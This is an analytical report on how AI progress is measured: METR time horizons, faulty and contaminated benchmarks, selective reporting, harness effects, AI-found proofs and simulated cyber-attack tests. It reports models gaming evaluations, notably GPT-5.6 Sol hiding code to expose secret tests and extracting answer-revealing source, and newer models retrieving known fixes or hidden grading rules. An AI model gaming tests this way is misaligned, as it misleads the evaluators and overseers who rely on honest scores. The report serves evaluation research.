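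The 80% horizons in some forecasts have a similar problem. Naam compares work inside OpenAI and Google with a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% for September 2026, which is derived by converting ECI scores into task lengths. On METR's suite, the best public models had 80% horizons of a little over an hour in April 2026. Reaching 26.7 hours would have taken more than four doublings in five months, so much of the gap between that figure and the companies' work probably comes from the difference between the ECI conversion and METR's measurements, rather than from the difference between benchmark tasks and real work.

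### Why the measure ran out

By 2026, the best models succeeded at almost everything in the suite except its longest tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had human completion times for five of those 31. The Decoder reports that only five tasks in the suite take 16 hours or longer.

The many short tasks add little information about a strong model's time horizon. In a logistic fit, the information from one attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so an attempt with a 50% chance of success provides about as much information as 13 attempts with a 98% chance. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks shorter than four minutes, so its estimated horizon depends mostly on a small number of long tasks.

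METR's correction of 3 March 2026 showed how weakly those tasks constrained the estimate. METR had made a mistake with regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. Fixing it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon by about two and a half hours without any new runs.

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page on 8 May and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The upper end of the interval for the model's time horizon is 6.5 times the lower end. At the pace since 2023, a gap that large represents about a year of progress, so it is unclear from the estimate whether the model was ahead of the trend or behind it.

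Then models began to get long tasks "right" by illegitimate means. Smith, writing for the news site gentic.news, reports that GPT-5.4 had a horizon of 5.7 hours if METR counted gamed runs as failures, compared with a headline figure of 13 hours. The problem was worse with GPT-5.6 Sol. In its report of 26 June 2026, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any public model it had tested on its standard harness. In some runs the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the secret tests. In another task it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with these runs:

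| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably gives too low a figure, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model did not do. Leaving those runs out removes the data from several of the long tasks that matter most. Someone could quote only the 11.3 hours to claim that progress had stopped since February, or only the 270 to claim that it had exploded. METR used other benchmarks and the long-run trend to conclude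 that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

### Longer tasks and other tests

METR has kept evaluating new models, but its horizon page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 without an estimate. In its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on a task to train a small language model as fast as possible on a limited budget. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's text.

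On 20 November 2026, METR published an updated horizon chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

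That is roughly what the trend on the older suite would have predicted. If the frontier had grown from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours at the rate since 2023, it would have reached about 25 hours when Astra came out in September. At the faster rate METR measured for models since 2024, a doubling every 89 days, it would have reached a little over 50. A 40-hour week falls between the two. But the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, so "a working week" now largely reflects someone's judgement of how long the work would take.

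METR also added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models did improve somewhat on the design task, though not enough to produce useful designs. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on it, while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". There are too few of these judgement tasks to say how fast models are improving at them.

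MirrorCode uses programming projects far longer than anything in the old suite. METR funded it and built it with Epoch AI, and Rein (2026) announced the preliminary results in *MirrorCode* in April. The model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. According to Epoch AI, the model can run the original, read the documentation and check its work against some of the tests, but about a third of the tests stay hidden. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including the hidden ones. The work is scored in a separate environment that does not contain the original program, and no model managed to cheat even when Epoch told it to try.

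Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch thinks this would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. The model took 14 hours and cost $251, and the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 led the MirrorCode benchmark with 56%, but all models failed the most complex projects. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the developers' finding that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

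This is good evidence that models were still improving on programming projects too long for METR's time horizon to measure reliably. It does not show that Opus 4.7 has a time horizon of several weeks, because the original program is a perfect specification, which programmers rarely have, and the time a human would need is a guess with an eightfold range. Models have probably also seen some of the original code during pretraining. But Epoch checked for signs of memorisation and found that models rebuilt some programs without these signs and failed to rebuild others with them, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the results.

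METR is also testing a measure that does not need long tasks. In a pilot, it randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and asked them to make the same training script run faster. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covers only one task, but the method could work with models of any ability as long as the task leaves room for improvement.

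### Criticisms that affect the level

Many objections to the time horizon concern the number of hours assigned to a given model. If every human completion time were three times too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same.

METR's contractors are new to each task, as a freelancer would be. An employee who already knows the code would often need less time, so a four-hour horizon represents less than four hours of that employee's work, as METR acknowledges. METR also leaves out people who gave up or got the task wrong. They might have needed much longer, so excluding them lowers the horizons. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor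 of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested.

Time horizons also differ greatly between fields. METR found horizons in mathematics similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were poor at perceiving the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. METR found broadly similar exponential trends across the fields it studied. If the horizon for visual computer use grew at the software rate of 6.9 times a year, it would be about two years behind software's. The measure may not work at all in some fields. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance programming jobs and models' success at them, although better-paid jobs presumably take longer.

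The tasks are also tidier than most work. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Project maintainers likewise reject some code that passes its tests. Agents' time horizons are therefore shorter on real work than on METR's tasks. The trend would also differ if the gap between tidy and messy work changed, and there are reasons to think it might grow.

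### Criticisms that affect the trend

Because METR's tasks are verifiable, companies can train their models on similar ones. *How to game the METR plot* argues that only 14 tasks lay in the range that determined recent models' horizons, and that most of these were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning jobs, which OpenAI has said it trains its coding models to do. Companies have good commercial reasons for such training apart from METR's chart, but it could make horizons on these tasks grow faster than models' ability at work that is harder to score.

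The choice of tasks can change the measured pace even when the models stay the same. When METR moved to its larger suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, raising the yearly growth factor from 4.6 to 6.9. GPT-4's estimated horizon fell and GPT-5's rose. METR thinks the added tasks came from a slightly different mix of difficulties. The change in pace was larger than any ErnestScribbler produced by varying the human times.

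Errors in human times affect the trend only if they grow or shrink with the length of the task. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that this could happen, because most of the long tasks have only estimated times. Even so, the effect would be limited. Suppose METR timed the four-minute tasks correctly but recorded eight-hour tasks as 16-hour tasks. The true increase, from four minutes to eight hours, would be 6.9 doublings instead of 7.9, so the true doubling time would be about 14% longer than the measured one. The same error would matter much more over a single year, which has far fewer doublings.

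METR's chart could also understate how fast horizons have grown. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger contractors, its times for long tasks are too short. ErnestScribbler could not test whether this happened.

Longer tasks tend to require more specialist knowledge as well as more steps. Someone who has never made an image model resistant to attack may spend much of a four-hour task reading about how to do it, while a model trained on the same material can start at once. The model's success would then be evidence of wide knowledge more than of an ability to carry out a long series of steps. If the share of specialist work rises with task length, part of the growth in the horizon reflects models' specialist knowledge, and long projects that need little of it could remain out of reach for longer than the trend suggests.

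Nguyen and Fithian found a more specific distortion. Instead of assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the time it takes a human, they estimated the relationship from the data and found almost no rise between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had horizons within this flat range, so some of the growth up to early 2025 came from models crossing a range in which longer tasks were hardly any harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of one hour, was already past that range, so the growth after it did not come from crossing it. From there to Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours, nine months later, the horizon doubled about every 113 days.

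## How public benchmark scores mislead: errors, leaked answers, selection and test conditions

A benchmark score can mislead for four reasons, whether it is used alone or combined with others in the ECI. Some of the test's official answers may be wrong, the model may have seen the answers in training, the developer may have published only flattering results, or the tools and budget the model had during the test may have affected its score. Errors in a test can make progress appear to stop when it has not. Leaked answers and selective reporting more often exaggerate progress, and test conditions can have either effect.

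### Errors in the tests

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions are faulty. Fourteen experts rechecked 100 questions from each of the exam's 57 subjects and found the errors concentrated in a few subjects. In virology, 57% of the questions had errors, and about a third had the wrong official answer.

With the ceiling near 93%, real improvement can look like a plateau. According to Lee, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, a gain of less than four points when only about seven were available. If both models lost every point on the faulty questions, GPT-4.1 made about half as many mistakes as GPT-4 on the sound ones.

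Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions released in 2025, was meant to leave more room for scores to rise. Its organisers accepted only questions that frontier models got wrong. This made the exam hard but also favoured questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Reviewers did not have to check the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientists, estimated that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. The organisers' own check of a similar subset found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers.

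In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam, passing 668 questions unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 unresolved. Many revisions corrected only the explanation, which does not affect scores, so these figures are not an error rate. On the text-only questions, the revisions raised GPT-5.2's score from 33% to 43% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 40% to 48%. On questions whose wording or official answer had changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. Its gains of 10 points on all text-only questions and 38 points on the changed ones imply that about 26% of the text-only questions had such a change. The new scores may be slightly too high, because the reviewers used models' answers to help find suspect questions, although experts made the final decisions.

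Errors also helped end the use of SWE-bench Verified, for a year and a half the standard test of AI programming. It consists of 500 real bug reports from open-source software. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having engineers screen out bad problems, but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and raises the question of whether this was due to the models or the test.

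OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests call a function named "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them honestly and all the other problems were sound, the highest honest score would be about 84%, only three points above the best score, which would leave little room for the test to show further improvement.

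Hidden tests can also be too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that stricter tests for 251 of the 500 problems lowered the scores of the top five agents by an average of 14.6 points. Lenient tests make models look more capable than they are, but distort the trend only if some generations of models benefit more than others.

Some published error rates are easy to misread. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives an error rate of 42% for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. But the axis on its chart is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that proved faulty. In that case, the error rate for the whole benchmark would be much lower.

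When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but it retracted that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. The best score had still climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It could exceed about 70% because some of the broken tasks were too easy rather than unsolvable, and because some models had found the answers.

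### Leaked answers

A benchmark becomes more vulnerable to contamination as it ages, because its questions and answers spread across the web. If later models have seen more of them, scores can rise without any improvement in ability. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that deleting exact copies from the training data may still leave paraphrases, discussions and fragments of solutions.

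Researchers can look for contamination by writing new questions as similar as possible to the old ones and checking whether scores fall. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K and found that some models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. The method works only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones. Researchers can also compare a model's scores on existing questions from before and after the end of its training data, but the later questions may be harder or cover different topics.

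A third method is to check whether a model can produce information it could not have worked out. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns on each SWE-bench Verified problem, to draw out memorized material. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem in some cases. Gemini did this for one problem when given only the problem's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem never clearly asked for, and the model's reasoning included the parameter's name and the software version that introduced it.

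Wrong official answers can also help reveal memorisation, because a model should rarely choose one unless it has memorised it. Gema and colleagues found that some models did as well on MMLU's faulty law and logic questions as on its sound ones.

These signs show that a model has seen part of a test, but not how many points it gained as a result. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an attempt to measure this in four open-weight base models on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one new question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Base models continue lists, so they tend to write more questions in the same style. The researchers counted another question from the test as leaked only if the model wrote it out with all its options or context and the official answer. They then recalculated the model's score with every leaked question marked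 wrong.

| Base model | Developer | HumanEval problems leaked | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | Tencent | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | Baidu | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

HumanEval is a set of short programming problems from 2021. ERNIE reproduced several of them in their original order and repeated the misspelling "examble" from one. It also wrote out 35% of the main set of GPQA, the graduate-level science test. Marking the leaked questions wrong moved ERNIE from first place to last.

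The adjusted scores are not estimates of true ability. Some are probably too low. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.7%, but a model this capable could presumably solve many of those problems without having seen them. Scores could also be too high, because a model may have benefited from seeing questions it never recited. The experiment also cannot show whether a developer trained on the tests deliberately or failed to filter them out.

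The same researchers tested two recent open-weight models as coding agents on original and altered versions of 89 tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The alterations may have made the tasks harder, so contamination probably explains only part of those drops. On another benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output referred to what appeared to be hidden grading rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. An automatic judge identified these cases, and in some the model may have guessed the rules. But if the newer model had seen more of the tests, comparing the two models' scores would overstate the progress between them.

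DeepSWE itself was meant to avoid contamination by using newly written tasks. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro but zero on DeepSWE, where GPT-5.5 led with 70%. DeepSWE's tasks are also harder, so the gap does not prove that Haiku's 39% came from leaked answers. New tests also lose their protection against contamination quickly. The drops on altered versions of DeepSWE's tasks came within six months of that report.

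There is no similar estimate in points for closed frontier models, because outsiders cannot run their base models. OpenAI's probe shows that these models were trained on some of SWE-bench Verified, which probably inflated their scores. Contamination is unlikely to explain most of the recent progress, since frontier models have also improved rapidly on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games.

### Choosing which results to publish

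A company can mislead people with accurate scores if it runs many tests and publishes only the best results. The clearest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on two million of these contests and found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately, then publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

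To show that this alone could raise a rating, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 38 points apart. Part of a gap like that can be a real difference in what users like, but picking the higher score is still unfair to a competitor that gets only one try.

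Companies can also train models on the kinds of questions the site's users tend to ask. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site and a commercial interest in changing the site's rules. That interest does not easily explain the results of the experiment with identical copies, however.

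Llama 4 became the best-known example of selective reporting. In April 2025 Meta advertised an Arena score that put Llama 4 Maverick in second place. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Stanford HAI notes that critics also suspected Meta of training on benchmark questions, which the company denied.

Small advantages on the Arena matter more now because the leading models are closer together. In March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another, about as much as one company might gain by picking the best of 27 identical copies. Outsiders also test new models on their own benchmarks more often than they used to. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* compares that model's published coding scores with its results on LatchBio's biology tests. Its coding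 scores were close to those of GPT-5.6, but in biology it performed more like the older Claude Opus 4.6. This gap suggests that Kimi K3 was tuned for public benchmarks but doesn't prove it, since a model can be better at coding than at biology. LatchBio also found that Kimi K3 kept referring to a "grader", even when there wasn't one.

Companies also decide which benchmarks to report. They stopped publishing MMLU scores after those levelled off, and OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified when progress on it had slowed. They had good reasons in both cases, but someone who reads only launch announcements will mostly see benchmarks where scores are still rising, and could miss a real plateau in an area that companies no longer report.

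### How test conditions change the score

Even with sound questions and no contamination, a model's score can vary widely with its tools, thinking time and number of attempts. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes tests by Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. Cursor ran models on two benchmarks made from old software bugs, once in the usual harness and once in a sealed one. The sealed harness removed the software's later history and blocked almost all internet access, so models could not look up how programmers had fixed the bugs.

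These are some of the results on SWE-bench Multilingual:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Usual harness | Sealed harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Maximum | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Maximum | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Maximum | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Low | 79.5% | 74.4% |

Opus 4.8 scored 15 points higher than Opus 4.6 in the usual harness, but only 6 points higher in the sealed one. More than half of the apparent progress came from the newer model's much greater use of information that the sealed harness removed. The bottom row shows the effect of the reasoning budget. With low effort, Opus 4.8 scored lower in the sealed harness than Opus 4.6 did with maximum effort, so someone who compared the two at those settings would conclude that Anthropic's models had got worse.

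A model that looks up an answer may still have been able to solve the problem without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8's score fell 14 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's automatic auditor found that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs in the usual harness, or about 55% of all tasks. If the whole drop came from those tasks, the model could still solve about three quarters of them without looking up the answer.

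Cursor sells a competing model and promotes its own benchmark, but that model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, at 20.7 points. The sealed harness may also be too strict to reflect real work, where programmers can search the web for documentation.

When this kind of inflation goes away, progress can look slower than it is. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined successful runs on five benchmarks and found that cheating generally became more common with each generation until mid-2026, then fell sharply on SWE-Bench Pro with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. In the paper's SWE-Bench Pro data, Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, which had cheated to pass 12 of those 13. The raw scores make the newer model look worse at programming, but the drop came mainly from less cheating.

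Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets at each task. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each task on any attempt. It scores 40% with one attempt per task, but 87% with four independent attempts if only one has to succeed. The real gain is usually smaller, because a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. Comparisons are fair only if every model gets the same number of attempts and the same method of choosing between them.

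Old models often look weaker than they were because their only published scores come from simple harnesses, the software around a model during a test. If a company compares such a score with its new model's result in a much better harness, some of the apparent improvement comes from the harness. Retesting the old model would help, but its company may have withdrawn it. New models can also look too weak when a standard harness leaves out something they need, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3 when it could not keep its hidden reasoning between moves.

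### What better testing can and cannot fix

Keeping questions private is the most direct protection against contamination, but it makes errors harder to find. Outsiders could recheck MMLU and HLE only because the questions were public. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of evaluators who hide part of their procedure, and warns that models can overfit to the formats and topics popular on Chatbot Arena. A company could train a model on those formats and topics without seeing any future question. Private questions may also leak, since testing a closed model usually means sending them to its developer's servers.

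Independent testing stops developers from choosing the conditions and reporting only the best run. Stanford HAI notes that outside testers have sometimes found lower scores than developers reported. Governments now do some of this testing. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a joint evaluation by the British and American AI institutes. But an independent tester who uses a faulty or leaked benchmark will reproduce its errors. Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied fixes from the software's history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

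Giving every model the same budget makes a comparison fairer, but the choice of budget still affects the result. A low limit penalises models that improve by thinking longer, and a high one can hide a large increase in cost. Testers can avoid much of the problem by publishing scores at several settings, as Cursor and ARC Prize do.

Benchmark makers can also repair a test, although this takes a lot of work. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks (66%). This is more than the 30% that OpenAI estimated were broken, because the 66% includes small clarifications and faults in the grading software. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. When they changed a task's instructions, an engineer who had not seen the original had to solve the task from the new text. The new version also blocks internet access and grades each solution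 on a clean copy of the software.

Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version. The repairs made the benchmark more trustworthy but left almost no room to measure further progress by frontier models. Opus 5 scored 98% even on a separate set of 51 hard tasks, on which the weakest model tested scored 52.9%.

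## New results in mathematics, security and science as evidence

An unsolved problem has no answer key that could contain mistakes and no published solution that a model could have memorised in training. In mathematics, a computer can also check whether a new answer is correct. Many of the proofs that AI models found in 2026 are written in Lean, a language in which software checks that each step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. The software rejects a proof with a gap that a human referee might miss in a 200-page argument. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem, but this takes far less reading than checking the proof by hand.

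Sometimes a problem is considered "open" only because nobody has noticed the solution. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists problems posed by Paul Erdős. From January 2024 to August 2025, the status of 111 problems changed from open to solved, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. Such an oversight is much less likely with a famous problem.

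AI solutions to mathematical problems may be creative even when they use familiar techniques. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognises a favourite trick of his in AI solutions to two unrelated problems, and calls the solutions deeply creative. The trick was probably in the model's training data, but mathematicians also make discoveries by using a known tool where nobody had thought to try it.

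### The mathematical record of 2026

In mid-2025, the headline achievement was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year later, AI models were solving problems that had defeated professionals:

| Date in 2026 | Company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 August | OpenAI | Ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade |
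| 6 October | OpenAI | 372 full or partial solutions, including a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis |
| 26 October | OpenAI | The local smoothing conjecture of 1991, about how sharply waves can focus |
| 20 November | Anthropic | The Riemann hypothesis, by an employee working with internal Claude models |
| 24 November | OpenAI | A disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and an algorithm for linear programming whose number of steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have |

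OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents the local smoothing proof, which also settles two other central conjectures in analysis. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, 2026) describes the questions answered on 24 November as the two big open problems in optimisation. The Hirsch conjecture was that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron.

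djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record was four in a year, so the recent rate is 16 times as high. Ranking by mentions favours problems with a name and a long history, but it does stop companies from choosing easy problems to count.

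djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures don't support the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which one might suspect because a computer can search a huge number of cases for one that breaks a rule.

The 16-fold increase does not mean that models are improving 16 times as fast. Open problems are those people have failed to solve, so a model slightly weaker than the best mathematicians will solve very few of them, while a slightly stronger one may solve dozens. Steady progress could therefore produce a sudden rise in solutions. The count also depends on effort, because a company can have a model try thousands of problems that few people have time to work on. The number of new solutions will eventually have to fall, since at the recent rate the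 remaining 68 problems would be solved in about a year, and they are probably harder than the 32 already solved.

### A weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a simple formula estimates how many there are below any number x. The Riemann hypothesis is about how wrong that estimate can be. It concerns the zeta function, which starts out as the sum

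ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and extends to complex numbers s, which have a real and an imaginary part. Each point where the function equals zero adds an error to the estimate, and if the point's real part is β, that error grows roughly as x^β.

The zeros that matter lie in the strip where β is between 0 and 1, arranged symmetrically around the line β = 1/2. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, they are all on that line and the error is roughly x^(1/2), the smallest possible. Before October, mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a thin region along each edge of the strip, and these regions get narrower further up. They could not rule out a zero at β = 0.999, or an error of about x^0.999.

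OpenAI's model proved that no nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8, so a quarter of the critical strip contains no zeros. This limits the error in estimating the number of primes below x to about x^(7/8), ignoring some smaller factors. For x = 10^80, the number of primes has 78 digits and the error is at most about 10^70, so about the first seven digits of the estimate are correct. Under the full Riemann hypothesis, about the first 37 would be correct. Anthropic's proof established the full hypothesis 45 days later.

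*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the October proof runs to 199 pages, but its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library. This makes it unlikely that the model proved something easier than it appears. The proof's paper introduces a new counting method and describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together. Tim Santens, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, had considered such a result "complete science fiction".

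### Failures and costs

Solved problems are impressive partly because readers don't see the failed attempts. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried before announcing its ten results in August. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a post by Mowshowitz, quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. Willison took this to be the price of each solution, although OpenAI's wording suggests a total. Either way, the estimate covers only the problems that were solved.

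A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI had solved at most 1% to 5% of the problems it tried. The commenter also reported that OpenAI's Noam Brown had mentioned failed attempts at the Millennium problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these, so the November proof solved the kind of problem that a frontier model had failed to solve a few months earlier.

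A fixed set of unsolved problems shows failures as well as successes. Epoch AI maintains a set of problems that nobody had solved when Epoch set them, but for which a program can check any proposed answer. One problem asks for a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. By August, AI systems had solved 3 of the 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones, according to the same comment.

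OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems for the October release. Leech and colleagues report that 63% of the 372 results are full solutions. That is about 234 solutions, or 6% of the problems tried. Another 27% of the results solve special cases. About 42% of the results have a complete Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others "could have issues" (Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*), and within four days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

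Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000. That is cheap compared with a mathematician's salary for the months or years such a problem might take. However, the proof about the zeta function did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure and probably cost much more.

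A low success rate does not make the successes less convincing, because a model cannot produce a correct 199-page proof by luck. The best of 27 chatbot ratings, by contrast, can be high through luck. The low success rate does mean that a mathematician who gave this model a single hard problem should have expected it to fail.

### A network with no planted way in

Tests in computer security also have clear results, because an attacker either gains control of a network or does not. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company network simulated by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic restricted access to the model because of its hacking ability.

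In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the improvement was uneven. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it was unclear whether the model was any better in practice at finding flaws.

AISI then built harder networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) gives the results for the hardest, a simulated research company with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2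 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

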